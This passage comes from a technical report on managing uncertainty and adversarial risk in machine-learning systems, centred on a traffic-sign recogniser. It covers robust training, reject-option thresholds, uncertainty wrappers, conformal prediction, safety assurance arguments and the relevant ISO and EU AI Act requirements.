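| Bounds on adversarial risk | 4.8–12.0% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Adversarial risk estimated from four other flights | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The robust version has a band 18% wider, and its advantage appears only in the adversarial risk, where its upper bound is about four times lower. An engineer who looked only at the ordinary risk would see little reason to prefer it.

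The check against other flights is rough because the researchers multiplied the observed error rate by four to imitate a choice among several changes, and hoped that the errors in this estimate would cancel out. The differences between flights also arose naturally, without an opponent. Campi and colleagues say their theory also covers a warning sign with a sticker on it, but they did not test this case. The theory applies only to models trained by a well-behaved kind of optimisation, so it does not cover deep image networks trained in the usual way.

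However, their practice of repeating the calculation for larger and larger sets of changes would suit a sign recogniser. Biggio and Roli similarly recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because a model that is more accurate than another on untouched images may be less accurate under attack.

### Preparing for an opponent before release

Developers have to decide which changes to allow for. They usually do this through threat modelling, which means listing who might attack and what each attacker wants, knows and can alter. For the German car, the list might include a passer-by with stickers, a supplier of labelled photographs and an employee with access to software updates. Biggio and Roli advise testing against an attacker who knows everything about the model, because defences that depend on hiding how the model works have often failed.

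To guard against the supplier and the employee, developers need to control data provenance, which means recording where each image came from, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. If one supplier turns out to be dishonest, the developers can remove that supplier's images and retrain. NIST also describes automatic cleaning, which removes training examples that look unusual or that reduce accuracy when added. This could also remove the recogniser's few images of snowy signs, because they look unusual too, so someone should look at the rejected images before deleting them.

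In the passer-by's case, robust training is more useful than ordinary data collection. In the example with 100 sticker positions, photographs of ten random positions have only a 10% chance of including the harmful one. Real images can be changed in far more than 100 ways. Retraining on a discovered weakness may also just move the weakness elsewhere, and the opponent can search again.

Collecting data can even help an attacker. NIST gives the example of industrial plants where engineers retrain attack detectors on data from daily operation. An attacker who feeds false signals into that data can cause the detectors to miss a later attack. A car maker that retrains its recogniser on images from customers' cars takes a similar risk.

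Extra data is more valuable when combined with adversarial training. Most models in the Cagliari study used additional or artificially varied images. The one CIFAR-10 model trained only on the original images had the lowest accuracy under attack, 49%, although its architecture may also have contributed.

### Responding to an opponent on the road

A second source of information helps most if the same attack cannot affect both. Five recognisers that read the same camera image are a poor safeguard because, as NIST notes, attacks made for one model often work on others. A map still lists a stop sign when someone has put stickers on the sign. The map may be out of date, and an attacker might tamper with it, but a disagreement between the map and the camera is reason enough for caution. Some studies found that models combining several kinds of input resist attacks better, but in others, attacks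 succeeded against all the inputs at once.

Access control protects the map, the update system and the stored training images. It can also limit how often outsiders query the recogniser, which makes the recogniser harder to study. It can't stop someone from putting stickers on a sign, so the manufacturer also needs a plan for incidents. Staff should save the image, have the stickers removed, warn other cars that use the same software and check whether similar signs have caused errors. They should also find out whether the training data was involved before they add new images to it.

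The car needs a fallback in the meantime, but an opponent may be trying to trigger it. If the car makes an emergency stop at every doubtful sign, the opponent can block a road with a few stickers. Slowing down and checking the map first gives the opponent less to gain.

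## In operation, when should the system act, ask or fall back?

When a car's label for a road sign is uncertain, slowing down loses a little time, while acting on a false label may cause a crash. Designers can weigh the delay against the risk of a crash to decide how uncertain a label must be before the car stops relying on it.

### A threshold from two costs

Let u be the probability that the label is wrong, C_e the cost of acting on a wrong label and C_f the cost of falling back. Acting costs u · C_e on average, because acting on a correct label costs nothing extra. Falling back costs C_f whether or not the label was right. The car should therefore fall back when

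u · C_e > C_f, or u > C_f / C_e.

If an error has a loss of 100 and a fallback has a loss of 2, the threshold is 2%. At u = 1%, acting has an average loss of 1, which is less than 2, so the car should act. At u = 5%, the average loss from acting is 5, so the car should fall back. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so they can be in any unit.

This is a form of Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. The penalty for falling back can also vary with the input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, if the penalty is 2 for slowing down on a quiet street and 20 for braking hard on a busy motorway, the thresholds are 2% and 20%.

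Some systems can also ask a person. Suppose asking the driver adds a loss of 0.5 for delay and attention, and the driver catches 90% of the errors. The total loss from asking is then 0.5 + 10u.

| Probability of error | Act | Ask | Fall back | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.53 | 2 | Act |
| 5% | 5 | 1.0 | 2 | Ask |
| 20% | 20 | 2.5 | 2 | Fall back |

With these costs, the car should act below about 0.6%, ask between there and 15%, and fall back above 15%.

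### When the stated probability is wrong

Suppose the car cannot ask, and the recogniser reports a 1% chance of error for images that it misreads 4% of the time. The car acts, with an average loss of 4, when falling back would have meant a loss of 2. If the recogniser reports 4% when the truth is 1%, the car falls back, with a loss of 2, when acting would have meant an average loss of 1. But reporting 10% instead of 13% changes nothing, since the car falls back either way. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows formally that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability is on.

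A 2% threshold still requires very accurate scores. Even after temperature scaling, one of the networks that Hekler and colleagues tested had an average gap of 1.6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, nearly as large as the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are significantly wrong, and a proposal to use several class-related thresholds.

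A mistake in the costs can also lead to the wrong decision. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, describe a game in which a player can keep $20 or pay it to open a box that contains either $100 or nothing. They calculate that she should open the box if an AI is at least 25% confident that the money is inside. The threshold should be 20%, because she ends up with $100 if she wins, nothing if she loses and $20 if she declines. They subtracted the $20 stake from the winning outcome but not from the other two.

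### How an uncertainty wrapper estimates the error

Fraunhofer's uncertainty wrappers estimate u from outside the recogniser, without relying on its softmax score. Gerber and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Developers list quality factors, such as rain or a dirty lens, and choose a way to measure each.
2. They run the recogniser on labelled images and record which answers are right. A program then learns a decision tree, a series of questions about the quality factors that sorts the images into groups with similar error rates.
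3. They sort a fresh, representative set of images into the same groups, count the errors in each and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level.
4. A separate scope check estimates the probability that the car is outside the conditions the recogniser was built for.
5. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and combines its bound with the result of the scope check.

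The upper bound protects against groups that look safe only because they are small. If a group has n independent images and no errors, the bound u at 99.9% confidence solves

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.001.

With 200 images, u is 3.4%, so the car would always fall back in that group under a 2% threshold, even though the recogniser made no mistakes in the test. The bound reaches 2% after 342 error-free images.

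In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel illustrate the result with a recogniser that reports "speed limit 50" in three cases. The wrapper puts the chance of error below 0.2% in dry weather in Germany, below 1.7% in German rain and below 100% in New York. With a 2% threshold, the car would act on both German readings and disregard the New York one. If an error cost 200 instead of 100, the threshold would be 1% and the car would also fall back in German rain.

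A decision tree has sharp boundaries, so a small change in its input can make the uncertainty estimate jump. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector whose estimate could jump as the distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. If such jumps cross the threshold, a car might repeatedly enter and leave its fallback. They tested five smoother alternatives in a driving simulator. All five reduced the jumps and improved some measures of accuracy, but they worsened other measures, were harder to interpret and ran more slowly. Developers could instead keep the tree and require the estimate to stay below the threshold for a second or two before the car resumes normal driving.

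### Ten frames of the same sign

A car's camera captures each sign many times as the car approaches. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used these repeated images to improve both the predicted label and the estimate of its uncertainty. They took series of images from the German traffic sign benchmark and added nine kinds of defect, such as rain, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. The recogniser misread 7.89% of single frames. Taking a majority vote over the frames seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth frame.

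Combining the uncertainties is harder. If each of two frames has a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both are wrong, but only if the errors are independent. They are not independent when, for example, dirt on a sign affects every frame. The researchers therefore gave the wrapper new factors, including the share of frames that agree with the voted label and the wrapper's certainty about those frames. The table compares this version with simpler rules. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. The last column gives the part of the score due to overconfidence.

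| How the frames' uncertainties are combined | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Take the highest | 0.0588 | Almost 0 |
| Wrapper with the new factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

For 65.9% of cases, the new wrapper put the chance of error at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. A car that accepts up to a 2% chance of error could act on at least these cases. The single-frame wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

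That bound may be too optimistic. Supporting 0.72% at this confidence level would take at least 956 independent error-free images, but the calibration set had only 392 original series of signs. Each series was varied 28 times with different defects, which provides useful evidence about weather but does not add different signs.

The experiment also left out the scope check and used only images within the intended scope, so it did not test how the wrapper would handle the American diamond. Stickers might even lower the wrapper's uncertainty estimate, because they can produce the same wrong label in all ten frames, and the estimate falls when the labels agree.

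According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the German specification of that name presents wrappers as one way to meet its requirements. The institute helped write the specification, and Kläs was deputy chairman, so the endorsement is not independent.

### The scope check

GPS can show whether the system is within a limit such as a national border. For limits that no sensor measures directly, the wrapper can use an uncertainty score based on SafeML's distance. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) introduced this score, which is 0 for distances below any in the calibration batches and 1 for distances above all of them. Developers can set a stricter limit on the score in some places, such as near schools.

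The score seems too coarse for a 2% threshold. In Fraunhofer IESE's demonstration, two of the ten batches of ordinary German signs scored 0.09 and 0.11. A car that treated these scores as probabilities of error would have fallen back both times. The scores are more useful for detecting a large change in surroundings than for adding a percentage point or two to the wrapper's estimate.

### Lists with a guaranteed hit rate

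Conformal prediction, which lists enough labels to include the right one at a chosen rate, gives a different kind of guarantee. To build such lists, developers take n labelled calibration images and score each as 1 minus the softmax score of its correct label. They sort these scores and take the k-th smallest, called q, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and α is the share of misses they will tolerate. For a new image, the list contains every label whose softmax score is at least 1 − q.

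With 999 calibration images and α = 2%, k is 980. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 98% chance of being among the lowest 980, in which case the correct label is on the list. This is true even if the network is badly calibrated, although its lists may be long. If q is 0.93, the list includes every label to which the network assigns a probability of at least 7%. If it assigns a smeared sign 60% for "30" and 40% for "80", both labels are on the list, and the car can keep to 30.

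The 98% is an average over all images. Suppose 800 of 1,000 lists contain a single label and all 20 misses are among them. A car that acts on every single-label list will be wrong 2.5% of the time, which exceeds the threshold. Coverage could also vary with conditions. If 5% of the images are taken at dusk, it could be 99% by day and only 79% at dusk. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) found that combining the two methods made the lists adapt better to the conditions. For the uncertainty of a single answer, the wrapper alone was the most reliable.

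The guarantee fails when operating data differ from calibration data, because the new score is then no longer equally likely to fall at any rank. If 15% of snowy images have scores above q, only 85% of their lists will contain the right label, and no one could tell this from the lists alone. For the American diamond, even a list of all 43 classes would not contain the right label.

*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* used conformal prediction to produce intervals for the accuracy of the boxes a detector drew around pedestrians in video. The intervals had close to the intended 90% coverage and were about 30% narrower than intervals based on the detector's confidence. But the calibration and test data came from different people in the same videos, so the result is weak evidence about coverage in a new city.

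### When does the cause change the decision?

If the car has only one fallback, it needs the total probability of error and not the cause. Let w be the probability that an image lies outside the training data, where the developers assume that every label is wrong, and e the probability of misreading a familiar image. Then

u = w + (1 − w) · e.

With w = 1% and e = 1.5%, u is about 2.5%, so the car should fall back. Two separate alarms, each set at 2%, would both have stayed silent. If t is the threshold and o = w / (1 − w) is the odds that the image is unfamiliar, the rule becomes

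e + (1 − t) · o > t.

*SCOD* (2024) proves that the best rule for a single reject option uses a weighted sum of two scores, one for the risk of error and one for unfamiliarity. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a similar rule with separate penalties for rejecting familiar inputs and accepting unfamiliar ones. Engineers may still need to estimate the two scores separately, but the decision depends on their weighted sum.

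The cause becomes useful when the car has a second response that works for only some causes, such as waiting for another frame. Suppose u is 6%, so the car would otherwise fall back at a cost of 2. Waiting costs 0.2. If the problem is temporary blur, the next frame will be clear and acting on it will cost 0.5 on average. Otherwise the car falls back after all. If b is the probability of temporary blur, waiting costs

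0.2 + 0.5b + 2(1 − b),

which is less than 2 if b is above about 13%. Even a rough diagnosis can therefore be useful, provided the car still has enough time to brake after waiting.

### Correcting the reading or the movement

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, used a simulated robot arm that had to lift a cube to test responses matched to the cause of uncertainty. They added random noise to the arm's sensor readings, doubled the cube's mass, or did both.

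Two signals triggered the responses. The "aleatoric" signal was the Mahalanobis distance between the current sensor readings and normal ones. If this distance was too high, the system replaced the reading with the average of five new ones. Five networks also predicted how the readings would change after each movement, and the "epistemic" signal was the error of their average prediction. If this error was too high, the system made the arm's movements 30% weaker. The researchers trained the networks on noisy readings paired with the true changes, so that sensor noise alone would rarely trigger the second response.

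The table gives the percentage of 1,000 attempts that succeeded.

| Response | No disturbance | Sensor noise | Double mass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always correct the readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always weaken the movements | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Do both if either signal is high | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Match the response to the signal | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

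The wrong response was sometimes worse than no response. Weaker movements reduced the success rate under sensor noise, and correcting accurate readings reduced it when the cube was heavy. Matching the response to the signal worked best in the disturbed cases, and its advantage was largest when both disturbances were present.

The comparison is less favourable to separation than it looks. The combined version used the same two signals but applied both responses whenever either was high, rather than using a well-tuned single score, so it weakened the movements on most steps when the sensors were noisy. When the researchers weakened movements by 15% instead of 30%, the gap under both disturbances shrank from 21 points to 16, which is still large. The correction also drew its new readings from the simulator's record of the arm's true state, which a real robot does not have. Kumar and colleagues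 acknowledge this and suggest a filter or a learned noise remover for physical robots.

The signals also needed calibration. When the threshold was set on separately sampled data, the epistemic signal exceeded it on more than 98% of steps in normal operation, because the arm's own movements produced different data. A 300-step calibration run reduced that share to below 1%.

### A larger network only when it might help

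*Calibrated Decomposition*, a November 2025 study by largely the same team, used separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to choose among five pedestrian detectors with 3.2 to 68.2 million parameters. A larger network may recognise an unfamiliar view, but it cannot recover details that blur has removed. The researchers therefore trained a controller to choose a larger detector when epistemic uncertainty was high, but not when only aleatoric uncertainty was high.

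The controller reduced computing, measured by the average number of parameters in use, by 58.2% compared with always using the largest detector. The overlap between predicted and true boxes changed by only 0.4%. A controller that used one combined score reduced computing by 44.6%, because it also chose larger detectors for blurred images.

Separating the causes of uncertainty therefore beat using a single score in both studies, but the evidence is narrow. *TRIAGE* repeats the tracking results, so they count only once. The researchers trained and evaluated the tracking controller on the same collection of videos, and neither study tested a car or a physical robot.

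Both studies also treat a large Mahalanobis distance as evidence of noise, whereas many detectors treat it as evidence that the input is unfamiliar. A clear image of a diamond-shaped American road sign could be far from the training images by this measure, so a car that used the same rule might wait for a better picture of a sign it could already see clearly.

### What falling back costs

In the robot study, unnecessary caution caused failures. With no disturbance, weakening every movement reduced the success rate from 100% to 88.6%, because the arm sometimes failed to grip the cube. For a car, stopping can itself cause a crash, especially in a motorway lane or just after a bend. If an emergency stop has a 5% chance of causing a crash, and a crash counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss from stopping is at least 5, and the threshold for stopping should be at least 5%. Slowing down has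 a different expected loss, so it needs its own threshold. A car also needs a fallback that works despite the fault that triggered it, since a car with a blinded camera may be unable to find a safe place to pull over.

If a system keeps asking people to confirm correct labels, they may start to confirm them without looking. If Groß and colleagues' car acted only on the 65.9% of cases with the lowest bound, it would ask the driver about the other third. Their overall error rate implies that the recogniser would be right in up to about 85% of those cases. If the driver catches 90% of errors, asking has the lowest expected loss when u is between 0.6% and 15%. If the driver catches only 50%, that range shrinks to between 1% and 3%, and at 20% asking is never the best choice. The developers should therefore measure how many errors drivers catch after weeks of questions, not just on the first day.

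Abstention can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose the recogniser misreads 45 of 900 signs by day (5%) and 10 of 100 at dusk (10%). By day its errors usually have low scores, so a threshold rejects 40 errors along with 60 correct answers. At dusk its errors often have high scores, so the same threshold rejects only two errors along with 18 correct answers. Among the accepted labels, the error rate is now 0.6% by day and still 10% at dusk. The overall rate is 1.5%, which meets a 2% limit even though the dusk rate is far above it. The same can happen with groups of people. For example, a hospital could lower its average error rate while patients in one age group see no improvement.

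A wrapper that treats dusk as a separate group would reveal the high error rate at dusk and make the car fall back then. But the car would also fall back if the recogniser were excellent at dusk and the developers had only 200 dusk test images to show it. People who drive mostly at dusk would then get a less useful system until the developers had tested more dusk signs.

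## How are the responses planned and justified from development to operation?

Developers who want the car to act at dusk have to decide how many more dusk signs to test. They must also explain to whoever approves the release why those tests and their other work make the recogniser safe enough, an explanation called the assurance argument.

### What a test without errors establishes

Suppose the recogniser reads n independent dusk signs without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

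(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An error-free test on 300 signs gives a bound of 1%, and showing that the recogniser misreads fewer than one sign in 10,000 takes an error-free test on about 30,000. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 signs. The uncertainty wrapper's stricter 99.9% confidence level replaces the 3 with about 7, so it needed 342 images to reach a bound of 2%.

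The signs have to be independent. If the 300 images are 30 frames each of ten signs, the developers may have little more than ten trials, and the exact bound for ten trials is 26%.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose none of the 300 test signs were snowy, but 5% of the signs on the road at dusk are. The recogniser might misread every snowy sign, so the error rate at dusk could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%.

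Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states the problem formally. Developers want a guarantee G, such as "never reads a limit too high", to hold for every input i that meets their assumptions A, such as a German road and a working camera. For a model M, this is

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for all i.

No realistic recogniser meets its guarantee on every input, so developers set a minimum probability that the guarantee holds. This probability weights each input by how often it occurs on the road. But a test counts every image equally, and nobody knows the true weights for something as complex as traffic.

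Burton therefore also wants other kinds of evidence, including how many of the model's errors the safeguards catch in use. If the recogniser misreads 5% of signs at dusk and a monitor catches 60% of those errors, 2% of the signs are still misread without being caught. His worked table for a pedestrian detector pairs each cause of error with a measure during design and another during operation, but some entries are blank. It lists only temperature scaling during design for poorly calibrated scores, and only an out-of-distribution detector during operation for distribution shift. Blank entries are useful to know about because the measure in the other phase must then address the cause by itself.

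### Doubt about the argument itself

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) trace uncertainty to three sources. The environment is complex and unpredictable, as the decorative blue board showed. The observations are imperfect, because lenses get wet and people mislabel images. The technical system may react unpredictably to an input such as a snowy sign. Stickers would probably count as uncertainty in the observations, because the older classification that Burton and Herd adapt includes possible deception in that category.

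They add assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about the argument. The evidence may be weak, the conclusion may not follow from it, or an argument that was once sound may no longer be. Two manufacturers could sell identical recognisers but have very different assurance uncertainty if one tested its recogniser on 30 signs at dusk and the other on 3,000.

Their model argument has one main claim, that the system meets its safety requirements, supported by five others:

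- The safety requirements are complete and suit the conditions of use.
- The training and test data are adequate.
- The design can meet the requirements.
- Tests show that the trained model does meet them.
- Measures in operation deal with the problems that remain or emerge.

To find gaps in the argument, Burton and Herd use a method by Hawkins and colleagues. At each step, they check whether the assumptions are right, whether the evidence is sound, and whether the claim follows from the evidence.

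Suppose the German developers claim that their monitor makes unfamiliar objects harmless because it caught 95% of 1,000 billboards and foreign signs. They assume they know what counts as unfamiliar, and they may be wrong. The evidence may also be unsound if the unfamiliar objects on real roads look more like German signs than the billboards did. And the claim may not follow from the evidence, because most of the dangerous errors may come from ordinary signs that the monitor accepts. The narrow statistical margin on the 95% does not resolve any of these doubts.

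Burton and Herd find the same three weaknesses in an out-of-distribution detector for pedestrians. They suggest dedicated tests with synthetic images for the second, and experiments on how often unfamiliar inputs cause errors for the third. The first is harder to address because it stems from the lack of a complete description of what a pedestrian can look like. One of their remedies is to change the requirement so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not, and the argument no longer depends on such a description.

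A comparable change for signs would be a rule that the car speeds up for a sign only if the map shows the same limit. A blue board misread as "speed limit 80" could then do little harm, even if the monitor did not detect the error. However, the car would not speed up for a genuine new limit until someone updated the map. The rule also would not help if the recogniser missed a stop sign.

If neither more evidence nor a simpler requirement closes a gap, the developers can restrict the conditions of use. Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible if the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the system is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. They considered such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023 if the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. A deep network that reads every sign on every road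 comes close to this last case, so restricting it to a few kinds of sign on mapped motorways would make a convincing argument more plausible.

### How much is a 98% worth?

The same two researchers, Herd and Burton (2024), later tried to quantify some of these doubts in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*. They trained a network on the German traffic sign benchmark and tested how well it recognised roadworks signs, which signal an automated car to hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of the 480 roadworks signs in the test set, a share (called recall) of 98%.

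They used subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, adding up to one. For r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 470 successes and 10 failures give an opinion with belief b = 0.975, disbelief d = 0.021 and uncertainty 0.004. This opinion is then discounted using a second opinion about whether the first is trustworthy. If the second opinion has belief B, the new belief is B · b and the new disbelief is B · d. The rest becomes uncertainty, which widens the range of plausible values for the recall.

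Herd and Burton lowered the recall estimate first for the network's calibration error and then for gaps in the test data. They represented the gaps by coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions, such as fog at night, that appear in the data. They had no measured value for coverage, so they tried several.

| What the estimate takes into account | Lower end of the range |
|---|---|
| Number of test images | 95.6% |
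| Also calibration | 94% |
| Also 99% coverage | 91% |
| Also 90% coverage | 70% |

They conclude that single figures tend to overstate performance and that developers should assume a recall of at most 94% here. The general warning is sound, but the exact figures are less reliable because the ranges are labelled 95% yet match 99% intervals. For 470 successes in 480, the 95% range starts at about 96.2%.

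The discount for calibration is also questionable. Temperature scaling changes a network's calibration without changing which class scores highest, so it would change the discount even though the network recognised the same signs. Recall does not measure calibration, which matters when the car uses the score to decide whether to act.

The discount for coverage looks too severe. At 90% coverage, the uncertainty rises to about 0.107, the same as if the developers had tested only 17 signs. But even if the untested conditions account for 10% of roadworks signs and the network misses every one, the recall would still be 0.9 × 97.9%, or 88%, well above 70%.

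The experiment also used only the operation that adds uncertainty, so a lower estimate was almost inevitable. Herd and Burton note that other operations could let good evidence, such as a robustness test, strengthen an estimate, and that further work must check how well the ranges capture the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the method is more useful for showing which doubt matters most than for setting a release threshold. In this experiment, coverage mattered most, so the developers would learn more from photographing missing conditions than from improving the calibration.

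### A plan for the four signs

The plan below turns the argument into assigned tasks for the German recogniser. Its thresholds are invented, based on the 2% limit used earlier. When a trigger occurs, the owner must act without waiting for a meeting to decide whether the evidence is worrying.

| Cause | Stage | Action | Owner | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Data | List sign types and countries the data leaves out | Data team | Project start; any change in sign law |
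| Unseen | Training | Hold out some sign classes to tune the monitor | Model team | Every training run |
| Unseen | Testing | Try the monitor on several kinds of strange object | Test team | Every release candidate |
| Unseen | Release | Restrict use to German roads, checked by GPS | Safety manager | No test evidence for another country |
| Unseen | Monitoring | Fall back and store the image | Field team | Monitor alarm |
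| Unseen | Update | Add the object to the tests; revise the domain | Safety manager | First confirmed example |
| Under-represented | Data | Photograph more readable signs of that kind | Data team | Fewer than 300 test signs in a group |
| Under-represented | Training | Add images in stages, with ordinary images as a control | Model team | Group error above 2% |
| Under-represented | Testing | Report an upper bound for every group | Test team | Every release candidate |
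| Under-represented | Release | Make the car fall back in that group | Safety manager | Upper bound above 2% |
| Under-represented | Monitoring | Count disagreements with the map by condition | Field team | A group's monthly rate doubles |
| Under-represented | Update | Retrain, then retest every group | Model team | Staged trial shows errors still falling |
| Degraded | Data | Record rain and lens condition with each image | Hardware team | Start of collection |
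| Degraded | Training | Teach the model to report "digits unreadable" | Model team | People cannot read the images either |
| Degraded | Testing | Wet the lens and compare sensors | Test team | New camera or housing |
| Degraded | Release | Fit a lens cleaner or exclude heavy rain | Hardware team | Error in rain above 2% |
| Degraded | Monitoring | Wait for another frame, then use the map or fall back | Field team | Estimated error above 2% |
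| Degraded | Update | Repair or replace the part; recalibrate the wrapper | Hardware team | Repeated alarms in dry weather |
| Manipulated | Data | Record who supplied and labelled each image | Security team | Every delivery |
| Manipulated | Training | Train against sticker-like changes | Model team | Stickers on the threat list |
| Manipulated | Testing | Attack the recogniser with full knowledge of it | Security team | Every release candidate |
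| Manipulated | Release | Protect updates; require the map check | Security team | Before any car receives the software |
| Manipulated | Monitoring | Slow down, compare with the map, report the sign | Field team | Clear image contradicts the map |
| Manipulated | Update | Remove the stickers; inspect the data before retraining | Security team | One confirmed attack |

For the monitoring rows, the car carries out the immediate response, and the field team is responsible for checking that the response works and sorting the stored images. The sorting matters because a wrong diagnosis triggers the response from the wrong row.

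The responses in different rows also affect one another. For example, the security team has to check photographs from customers' cars for tampering before the model team trains on them. Retraining for snow also changes how the network handles other conditions. An earlier error-free test covered only the old version, so the developers cannot simply apply its 3/n bound to the new one. Burton and Herd likewise ask for evidence that an update that improves one property has not unacceptably worsened another.

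### What the rules require

ISO 21448 sets out the search for unknown hazardous scenarios. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the accompanying measures, including better sensors, changes to what the system does, redundancy, fail-safe mechanisms and testing.

A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 21448 and the older malfunction standard to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for managing uncertainty, a life cycle for datasets, field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and renewed validation and approval after retraining. It sets no universal error rate. ISO explains that applications vary too widely and methods change too fast for detailed requirements, so each project needs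 its own argument. The specification may soon change, since ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

Article 10 of the AI Act, a European Union law, requires data for systems classed as high-risk to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, including the place of use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the rules on robustness and cybersecurity, which treat accidents and attacks separately. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Systems must also resist attacks, with measures where appropriate against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale.

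None of these texts uses the four causes as its headings, but their duties fit them roughly as follows.

| Cause | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Refine the description of inputs; collect field data | Resilience to errors; monitoring after sale |
| Under-represented | Improve the system or restrict its use | Analyse, check and maintain datasets | Representative data |
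| Degraded | Better sensors, redundancy, fail-safes | Safety measures in design and operation | Robustness, possibly through backups |
| Manipulated | Excluded | Not among the causes named in its scope | Measures against poisoning and deceptive inputs |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that only a few articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I, which includes the rules for approving motor vehicles. The last column is therefore not a list of the car maker's present duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, the laws for such products will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Those articles cover data, robustness and cybersecurity, among other things, but the monitoring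 duty is in Article 72. For a fully automated car, the vehicle approval rules already impose a duty to monitor the car in service.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I. The second date applies directly to the maker of a high-risk eye-scan system, because medical devices are in Section A of that annex. The timing for the sign recogniser depends on when the vehicle laws change.

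Providers directly subject to the Act also need to plan their updates early. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A provider that expects to retrain every winter should therefore describe those updates in the initial assessment.

### Does a full table give false confidence?

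A reviewer could find all 24 rows of the plan complete and still miss a cause that the developers left out. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They warn that the whole safety assessment may become invalid if an assumption about the system or its safeguards fails, and that many assessments never write their assumptions down. They add that no current method can provide complete safety guarantees.

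Burton and Herd treat the argument as provisional. If observations from the field support its assumptions, the manufacturer can cautiously extend the conditions of use. If observations contradict the argument, the manufacturer may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until a new argument is ready.

This answer is good only if the evidence arrives, and evidence of silent errors may arrive slowly. Suppose the monitor misses all of the roughly 1,000 strange boards that the earlier fleet of 100,000 cars passes each year. If the cars store a random 1% of sign images, they will capture about ten of these boards a year. They will pass about 83 in the first month, with a 43% chance of capturing none. At one sign per kilometre, the year's ten boards would also be among some ten million stored images. Comparing labels with the map would narrow the search, but only where the map is right.

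Revision improves the argument over time, but the argument is still incomplete at release. This favours starting with few cars on a limited set of roads, although problems also take longer to find with a small fleet. A thousand of these cars would together pass only about ten strange boards a year.

The developers can give the provisional status practical effect by writing down beforehand what would defeat each claim. For instance, they could withdraw the claim that 300 dusk signs represent dusk driving if disagreements with the map at dusk exceed a stated rate. The plan also needs a row for errors that fit none of the four causes. The safety manager could be responsible for it, with a fixed deadline for explaining each error. If nobody finds the cause by then, the car would stop using the recogniser in those conditions until somebody does.

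## Does the separation work for language models and agents?

When the recogniser's input is degraded, the plan is to clean the lens, use another sensor or take another frame. A language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, usually gets its input from people, who often leave out something that matters. Unlike the recogniser, it can ask them what they meant.

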